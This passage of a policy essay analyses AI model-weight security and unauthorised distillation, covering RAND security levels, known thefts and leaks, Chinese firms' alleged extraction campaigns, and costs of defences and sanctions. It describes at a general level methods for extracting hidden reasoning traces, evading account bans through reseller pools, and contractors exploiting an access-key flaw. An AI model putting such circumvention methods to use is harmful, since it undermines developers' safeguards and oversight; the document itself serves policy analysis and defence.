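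Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is better evidence because the company describes the limits of its own security. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, says that Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that higher standard.

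This fits the newspaper's rating quite well. RAND's third class of attacker consists of criminal syndicates and insiders. A company that can handle the syndicates but makes no promise about the more sophisticated insiders would be at or just below SL3. The match is approximate because Anthropic uses its own scale. Anthropic's view that its rivals are no better is a judgment about systems it can't inspect.

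According to ai.rud.is, the report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, blocking of unapproved programs, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for the most privileged accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but blacked them out in the public version and did not say which six controls they concern. The redaction is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't judge from the list how secure the weights are.

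Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others. It expects AI to improve attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. As it checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

The number of providers matters because a developer's weights sit on other companies' machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argues that weights are at most as secure as the company that hosts them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spying teams. The post interprets that promise as covering spies at the hosting companies, and concludes that Anthropic was probably breaking it. Staff at Anthropic disputed this, and who is right depends on how one reads the promise.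 The general point about hosts is sound, since someone who controls the building and the hardware has opportunities that an outsider lacks. But a host's weaknesses don't automatically become the developer's, because the developer can encrypt weights or restrict what the host's employees can do.

Most developers say they intend to protect weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that 11 company policies covered weight security and nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company can have such a policy without having reached any particular level of security. Anthropic's policy, as revised in 2026, names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry, according to thezvi's blog commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If the December rating is right, Anthropic is recommending a standard at least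 one level above its own practice.

### The price of SL4 and SL5

RAND's lower security levels are largely ordinary good practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers can begin now on the third level of protection for insights, which requires formal classification of data, programmes to detect disloyal staff, divided networks and checks on suppliers. The fourth and fifth levels include measures that would change how a research company works, such as isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

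Rosen's list of measures for protecting weights includes cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting staff access. World Journal reports that she told the Financial Times this would slow the adjustment and improvement of models, at a real economic cost. A researcher who can now try an idea in an afternoon would have to get approval, bring the data into an isolated facility and have someone check the results before taking them out. Even if this added only a few hours to each experiment, a team that runs thousands of them would lose a lot of time.

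Selling access to a model also limits how far a company can isolate the weights, as RAND points out, because customers expect to reach the model over the internet at any hour. A developer could isolate the weights much more strictly before release, when they are also worth most to a thief. But it eventually has to put the model on servers that the public can reach.

Whether the higher security levels are worth the delay to research depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that they slow research by 10 per cent, or about 1.2 months of progress a year, and that a theft would wipe out a four-month lead. If the developer cares only about its lead, the extra security is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 30 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 4). With a slowdown of 3 per cent, the threshold falls to 9 points. A company that doubts it will be robbed this year can rationally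 stay at SL3.

Theft can harm the public as well as erode the company's lead, because a thief who removes the model's safeguards may then harm people who have nothing to do with the developer. A government that counts those harms should want more security than the company would choose. This is the best argument for the view of Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency. She told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement would also remove part of the competitive problem. If all American companies had to slow down together, they would lose ground only to foreign rivals, whereas a company that slows down alone loses ground to every rival.

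Companies can't buy some of the higher-level security measures. Only governments hold the classified information about which foreign intelligence services are targeting which companies, and how. Rosen wants the US government to share such assessments and specialist expertise. The RAND team thinks some measures at the fourth and fifth security levels, perhaps including staff vetting, may be impossible without government help. It advises companies that may eventually need those levels to start planning buildings, vetting and supplier checks now, because these take years.

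Government security standards do not always prevent theft. Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, copied a large quantity of the National Security Agency's files in 2013, and three years later a group called the Shadow Brokers began to publish the agency's hacking tools. Strict vetting could also drive away people AI companies need. American technology companies employ many skilled workers of Asian origin, and Babel notes fears that the campaign against espionage is feeding xenophobia. A company that drives away a good researcher who would never have stolen anything still loses that researcher's knowledge, and a competitor may gain it.

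### What thieves have actually taken

An employee carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets from an American company. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, according to the US Justice Department, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. The pages described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

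In March 2024 prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. A new indictment in February 2025 replaced these with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14. The law allows up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and up to 10 for each theft count.

Ding had connections to China. While still employed by Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. Prosecutors also showed the jury his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he said he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure of international standard. But economic espionage under American law requires only that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government, or a body linked to it, would benefit.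 Prosecutors don't have to show that the government asked for the material or knew about it. The verdict therefore establishes whom Ding meant to help, but not whether any official directed him.

The case supports what RAND's experts said about people. Ding needed no special skill to get in because Google had given him access. If a scanned page takes up 100 kilobytes, 2,000 pages would take up 200 megabytes and could be uploaded over a 1 Mbit/s connection in less than half an hour. According to the indictment, Google detected an upload in December 2023, about seven months after the main copying had ended. At the trial, his lawyer argued that the documents were hardly secrets because thousands of Google employees could see them. The jury disagreed, but anyone designing compartments to limit access should still consider how many people can see each document.

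OpenAI's breach in early 2023 also involved knowledge rather than weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024, in Cade Metz's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*, that an intruder had got into the company's internal messaging system and taken details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI has published no evidence for that belief, so outsiders have little basis for judging it.

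A phishing (deceptive email) campaign in 2024 was more strongly linked to a state but achieved less. In May that year Proofpoint, an email security company, described malicious messages sent to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation. It suggested that the senders wanted non-public information about generative AI, but did not confidently attribute the campaign to a state. In October OpenAI disclosed that a group it called SweetSpecter, which it suspected of being based in China, had sent such messages to its employees' personal and work accounts. OpenAI said its defences had kept the messages out of the work accounts. China's government routinely denies hacking foreign companies. Even if the group was based in China, that would not show that it worked for the government, though its interest in AI researchers would be expected if it did.

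The clearest losses of complete weights came from people with whom the developers had chosen to share them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cited Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak had a known connection to a state, but both are relevant to the argument about hosts and suppliers because the developer's own security did not stop the leak once an outside party had a copy.

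Suppliers were also the weak point in an incident that Anthropic discovered in April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, and used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that the route stayed open for several weeks, with Mythos Preview reachable for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the route from an outside tip and closed it within 90 minutes. The contractors took neither weights nor customer data, and nobody has alleged a link to a state.

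| Case | What the person or group obtained | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Documents on chips and data-centre systems | Jury found intent to benefit China; no proof that officials directed him |
| OpenAI messaging system, 2023 | Details of internal technical discussions | OpenAI believed there was none |
| LLaMA and Mistral leaks, 2023–24 | Complete weights, or a compressed copy | None known |
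| Phishing of AI staff, 2024 | Nothing from work accounts, according to OpenAI | Suspected base in China; no proven state direction |
| Anthropic's suppliers, 2026 | Unauthorised use of models; no weights | None alleged |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Data and incomplete models | Company blamed criminals for the first breach and named nobody for the second |

The cases mainly show how companies fare against attackers in the lower half of RAND's scale. Insiders, contractors and criminals rank at OC3 or below, and several of them got what they wanted. A company that really met SL3 should have stopped most of them, so there is a good case for reaching SL3 before spending heavily on shielded rooms. Trusted outsiders deserve particular attention because they had a part in the LLaMA and Mistral leaks and in the misuse of Anthropic's models.

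The record contains much less evidence about OC4 and OC5. A state may have been behind the phishing campaign, but sending a few malicious emails takes far less effort than a year's work by 100 specialists. Such operations may still have happened without becoming public. Suppose that states had stolen weights five times and that each theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 59 per cent (0.9^5). If each had an even chance, it would be only 3 per cent. Google took months to notice that an employee had uploaded its files to his own account, and Anthropic needed a tip to find out about its contractors, so the one-in-ten chance seems more realistic for a professional intelligence service trying to stay hidden.

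## Copying a model by collecting its answers

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so the copier doesn't have to break into the developer's systems. But the copier never obtains the original model and must train its own to behave similarly.

### How answers become abilities

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, it learns particular skills by imitating good solutions and by practising on problems whose answers can be checked. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains how answers from a stronger model can help in both phases.

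Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to get better at repairing faulty software. It sends thousands of repair tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and discards the answers that don't work. It then trains the student to produce the remaining answers. For each word in an answer, the training program looks up the probability, r, that the student assigned to the word the teacher chose, and counts −ln r as the error. The error is about 3.0 if the student gave that word a 5 per cent chance, and about 0.5 if it gave it 60 per cent. The program repeatedly adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error. If the tasks are varied enough, the student learns methods that also work on new tasks.

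The teacher can also invent new tasks, remove errors from training data or grade the student's own attempts. Grading is valuable because some work is hard to assess. CNAS gives the example of converting a large program into another programming language while preserving every feature, where only a very capable model can judge whether the conversion succeeded. A student trained on such a grader's feedback may eventually outperform its teacher at some tasks, which is much less likely if it only imitates the teacher's answers.

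The most sought-after answers include a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem. For 17 × 24, the answer 408 alone doesn't show a student model how to get there. A trace that multiplies 17 by 20 and by 4, then adds the results, 340 and 68, shows a method that works for other numbers too. Leading American developers usually hide the full trace and show customers a short summary, but this isn't enough to prevent copying. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct plausible reasoning from what customers can see. Student models trained on the reconstructed reasoning did better than those trained on answers and summaries alone.

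### What a distiller gets compared with a thief

A distiller gets only the behaviour that its questions bring out, while someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities they never thought to ask about. How good the copy becomes depends partly on how many answers the distiller can collect and how much computing power it has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI and Anthropic belong. The distiller also needs a decent base model and good engineers. It can then fit the new model to its own chips, release it under its own name and keep improving it.

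A developer that distils its own model has an advantage over outsiders, because it can see the probability the model gave to each possible answer. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean showed how informative these probabilities are. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using a larger network's probabilities, leaving out every example of a 3. After they corrected one setting, the small network recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. An outsider who receives only finished text needs more answers to make up for the missing probabilities.

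Distillation also doesn't work on a model that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) mentions no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the company does not offer to the general public. A developer can therefore prevent distillation by not selling a model, but it loses the revenue, and the weights can still be stolen.

A model's refusals give limited protection against distillation. If the model refuses to write attack code, a distiller gets no attack code to imitate. But Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even if the collected answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. The original model's safeguards don't carry over, so the distilled model is only as safe as its own developer makes it.

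### When distillation is unauthorised

AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers do the same with its models. The American companies object to distillation that breaks their terms, and they usually allege deception as well, such as the use of false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys.

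CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" more narrowly, as unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary or an organisation under that adversary's jurisdiction. If a Chinese company and a Californian one broke the same contract in the same way, only the Chinese company's extraction would count. This definition may suit a paper about national security, but it would be a poor basis for measuring how common unauthorised extraction is.

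### The companies' allegations

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Its September report added four more developers and gave much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
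|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

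The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they don't measure how much ability the developers copied. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. It used some of those exchanges as training data, but may have used others only to answer its customers.

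Anthropic has described its evidence but has not published the records behind it. In February it said it had linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is the kind of evidence one would expect if the accusations were true. But Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so independent access to the records would help a lot in judging its claims.

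OpenAI's claims are vaguer. In a February memo, it told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers and mentioned Chinese university laboratories, The Deep View reported in *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

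In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It said the operators had not broken its encryption or entered a database. The attempt peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI believed that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the attempt but was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI did not say how many requests succeeded.

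Outside researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, according to their paper dated 10 August. They reported that the same attacks failed after the companies responded. This supports the claim that the weakness existed, but not that Moonshot exploited it.

Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raised the possibility that Moonshot had used the material to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the requests peaked, so most of them came too late to help train that version. The answers could have helped train a later model.

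### The American government's advisory

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six firms of distilling US companies' AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of these firms' model development and says it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies give no reasons for the judgment about government awareness where they make it. If correct, it would make the firms state-linked, but it does not mean that Beijing ordered the distillation.

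One of Anthropic's findings suggests that Beijing was not closely supervising Moonshot. Among the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude, Anthropic found surveillance footage uploaded by someone it considered likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. If Beijing had known exactly what Moonshot was doing, it probably would not have let such material go to an American company. Beijing could still have known in general that Chinese developers were distilling American models.

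Some of the advisory's dates don't fit together. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the models on the list existed.

| Model listed as a source | Public release | Available before the first R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
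|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

Later DeepSeek models may explain part of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released models in the V3 series until December, so a late V3 model could have learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But DeepSeek couldn't have used Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025. The agencies may have combined evidence from several periods under one date. The dating error wouldn't make the accusation false, but it is in one of the few parts of the advisory that outsiders can check.

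The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so training on its answers probably didn't need permission. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The only distillation attempt on Fable that Anthropic's report describes is an unsuccessful one by Zhipu. The agencies may have had intelligence or records from cloud companies that Anthropic lacked, but the public evidence does not support the claim about Fable.

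### How China and Moonshot replied

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and said it helps developing countries benefit from AI. *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, in the state-run Global Times, also reports the ministry's complaint that American companies abuse their market power by putting overly broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements. The ministry objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private companies and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power and data.

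Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also offered talks between the two governments and warned of "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

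The Commerce Ministry's best-supported point is that American companies distil Chinese models too. Nvidia has disclosed training its Nemotron models on answers from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen. But DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows this, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid it. The ministry's complaint about geographic restrictions is stronger, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and Chinese developers have no ordinary way to buy access. This lack of access is a reason to object to the terms, but it doesn't justify using false names and stolen cards, which the ministry's statement doesn't address.

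Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, and rejected suggestions that distillation explained them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's explanation and Anthropic's allegations could both be true, because a better architecture helps a model learn more from its data, and some of that data could be Claude's answers.

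### How much distillation explains

Nobody outside the Chinese AI companies can say how much distillation has improved their models. Measuring this cleanly would require training a Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the collected answers and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, which could be because science and programming skills are easier to distil or because Chinese developers concentrate on useful work.

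CNAS still considers the effect large, partly because competitive companies would be making a "remarkable strategic error" by using distillation if it weren't worthwhile. This is a good reason to think that distillation helps, but not that it is indispensable, because a company would also use an inexpensive method that saved it three months.

The think tank's argument from volume is weaker. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on only 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of the total would exceed R1's data by orders of magnitude, but a third would be 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. The companies also did not take equal shares, and DeepSeek accounted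 for under 1 per cent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's own data set. CNAS's argument holds for MiniMax and Moonshot, and perhaps for DeepSeek's much heavier use in July.

Some specialists doubt that DeepSeek needed to distill OpenAI's models to build R1. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper for Nature in 2025, said he couldn't be certain that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it worked well without them. R1 dates from early 2025, and his assessment may not apply to later models.

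### What the defences cost

Anti-distillation measures test deterrence by denial in practice. In the rule p × V > C + q × L, p is now the distiller's chance of getting useful answers, and C is what it spends to get them. The measures are meant to lower p and V and raise C.

Account checks mainly raise C. Anthropic can require users it suspects to prove their identity, and it tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation and ban them together. But resellers known as transfer stations keep large stocks of accounts and replace the banned ones. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. CNAS found that one reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. Developers can also avoid needing an account by buying other people's saved conversations with Claude, as SenseTime allegedly did.

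Hiding the reasoning lowers p for each request, but a distiller can easily try again. Anthropic describes one developer that tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different way of extracting Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, and the developer built a larger campaign on the few that worked. If each method has a one-in-a-thousand chance, 12,000 attempts will produce about 12 successes. The defender then has to find and close those routes before the distiller can use them widely. Anthropic has since made it harder to manipulate the conversation that comes before the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also affects honest users, who see only a summary and have less to go on when checking how the model reached its answer.

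Degrading answers can reduce V, the value of what the distiller collects. The agencies advise companies to vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning, or move suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. An unnoticed change can spoil a data set but can't deter anyone from collecting it. Publicising the possibility of such changes may deter more, because a distiller then has to pay to check every answer. The agencies report that Chinese developers already have systems for detecting altered answers.

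This defence could harm honest customers who are mistaken for distillers. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand is a distiller, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of distillers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of a million users, it flags 950 distillers and 9,990 honest users, so more than nine in ten of the people given worse answers have done nothing wrong, and they can't appeal because they don't know it is happening. The Frontier Model Forum says each of the common distillation methods also has benign uses, which makes detection difficult. For example, a researcher who asks a model to grade thousands of answers may look just like a distiller. The agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour, which would help those groups but not ordinary businesses.

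Companies could make fewer such mistakes by sharing what they see, since a distiller who spreads requests over several providers shows each of them only a fragment. OpenAI and Anthropic say they share information about these campaigns. CNAS thinks uncertainty about competition and privacy law slows this sharing, and cloud companies often promise customers not to show their conversations to the model's developer. CNAS proposes sharing account details and coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts. This would protect privacy better, but a customer wrongly flagged by one company might then have trouble with all of them.

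### The reported delays

In late November, a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, gave the first detailed account of these measures slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason. Another said that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately comment.

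The longer delays in the report come mainly from limits on computing power. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. It could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Existing operators have 90 days to obtain licences, so the rule is unlikely to be the main reason GLM-5.5 was already late in November. An earlier chip shortage could be, and other press reports had blamed one for postponed releases at GLM's developer.

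Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that anti-distillation measures should have an effect sooner than computing limits, because they interfere with the post-training of intermediate models, while computing limits would hurt the pre-training of new flagships. The first case doesn't fit this prediction neatly. Z.ai's flagship was late, but it released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, on time or at least in the same week as the report. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model and may already have had the data it needed. The evidence for any slowdown still comes from a few anonymous people, and employees of a company behind schedule may prefer to blame an outside obstacle.

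### Did the attempts fall, or only the yield?

According to Reuters, the companies got less useful data for the same effort. The account does not show that they tried less often. Anthropic's published counts rose between February and September, though they cover different periods and better detection may explain part of the rise.

A rising count can even mean that the safeguards are working. Suppose a developer wants a million usable reasoning traces. If half its requests produce one, it needs 2 million requests. If better safeguards cut the success rate to one in twenty, it needs 20 million. At an assumed 40 cents a request, the bill rises from $800,000 to $8 million. The increase may slow the developer down, but it may well continue, because $8 million is still small compared with the hundreds of millions it would otherwise spend.

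Zhipu's attempt to extract hacking skills from Fable is the clearest case of a company giving up, but it also shows the limits of denial. Zhipu stopped after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, its employees then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The same month Anthropic reported this, an American developer judged Zhipu's newest open model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete software attacks, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Nobody has shown that distillation produced this ability, but Fable's safeguards evidently didn't prevent it.

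Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta follows the same pattern. Anthropic might therefore see fewer attempts on its models while the total across developers stays the same. Denial would work much better if every developer with a comparable model adopted similar safeguards, but even then, one successful distiller can publish an open model from which the others can learn legally.

A company deterred from copying a model this way would have to get its training data elsewhere, probably by paying experts to write and grade difficult tasks. CNAS describes China's industry for this work as underdeveloped. If Chinese developers began to spend heavily on it, that would be better evidence of deterrence than account bans.

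## Punishing theft with charges, sanctions and export controls

Punishment deters theft by raising the chance of a response (q) or the loss that the response would cause (L). To raise either, a government has to name a culprit and accept some harm to its own interests.

### What investigators can establish and what they can publish

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as work done at several levels. Technicians reconstruct how intruders got in and what they took. Analysts ask what the operation was for and what sort of organisation could have run it. Officials then decide whom to hold responsible. Technicians can often answer their questions from server logs, but the logs rarely show who ordered the intrusion.

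In the distillation cases, account records and payment details may lead to a company and even to named employees, but not to an official. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed another kind of evidence in July 2026, when he said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output, and traces of it can survive in another model trained on that output. Finding one would suggest that the Chinese developer had trained on an American model's output, but it wouldn't show how the developer got that output. The developer might have used false accounts, bought saved conversations or collected text that other people had put online.

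Investigators also can't publish everything they know. If an agency learned of a campaign by intercepting messages, publishing them would lead the senders to change how they communicate. Much of the other evidence belongs to the AI companies and concerns their customers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, is a bill that would create a public list of distillers. As introduced, it would bar the State Department from publishing a company's confidential information on that list without the company's permission. Critics cited by SUN MEDIA, a Taiwanese news service, object that the list would require too little evidence and might rely on the AI companies' own disclosures. They want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. This seems a modest request, since an accused company can't answer a charge without knowing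 what it is based on.

Convicting someone of a crime requires stronger proof than putting a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. American prosecutors have to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt. A committee of officials can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company threatens American interests. That evidence can stay secret. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes the records behind listings as legally durable but often opaque to the public. A government that has good evidence but can publish little of it will therefore tend to prefer listings to trials.

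It is easier to hold a state responsible for theft by an intelligence unit than for theft by a company acting with the state's awareness. According to the indictment, the five Chinese officers whom American prosecutors charged in 2014 belonged to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. Once investigators had placed the hackers in that unit, they didn't need to find an order, because an army's conduct is the state's conduct. With a private company, they have to find out what officials knew or did, and the proof may lie in an unrecorded conversation. Even proof that officials knew may not be enough to make the state responsible. H.R. 8283 would have American officials identify any government agency that gave a distiller "material assistance", and keeping quiet about a campaign would probably not meet that test.

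But a company is easier to hurt than a spy because it has a name, products, investors and customers abroad. Penalties reach the people who decided to steal if the company acted on its own initiative. But if Beijing wanted the material, it can compensate the company with subsidies or state contracts, which reduces L.

### What each penalty costs, and whom

Criminal charges are a serious threat to people who live in the United States or travel to countries that will extradite them. American authorities could arrest Linwei Ding because he worked for Google in California. Police in Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who was seeking aviation secrets, when he travelled there in 2018. An American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, and he returned to China in a prisoner exchange two years later. An officer who stays in China mainly loses the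 freedom to travel. Charges also carry a risk for prosecutors, who have to produce their evidence in court if the defendant appears. They would probably do better to charge a distiller with fraud than with theft of trade secrets, because it is hard to argue that answers sold to any paying customer are secret.

Exporters need a licence, which they often can't get, to send American goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List. The company loses supplies, and its suppliers lose sales. The extra loss may be small for Chinese AI developers because the United States already restricts the chips they want most. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, when the Commerce Department accused it of helping to modernise China's military. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on China report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology rated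 Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model at hacking to date. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu was distilling Claude in June and July 2026, about a year and a half after the listing. The listing may have slowed Zhipu's progress, but the threat of being listed could no longer deter it.

Blocking sanctions go further, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so foreign banks and customers tend to keep away too. But sanctions would hurt Americans too. Just Security notes that they would disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Cursor could face such questions, because its flagship model started from one of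 Moonshot's. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether published model weights would qualify.

Limits on computing power work differently. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips for any data centre that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre already has, if the owner starts using them to provide such access.

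The limit would constrain a company training its next flagship model long before it constrained an intelligence service that wanted a model for hacking. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model, which would take about five months on 750 similar chips. A frontier run would take much longer. Running a stolen model requires far fewer chips. A two-terabyte model would fill the memory of about 25 H100s, so 750 chips could hold up to 30 copies.

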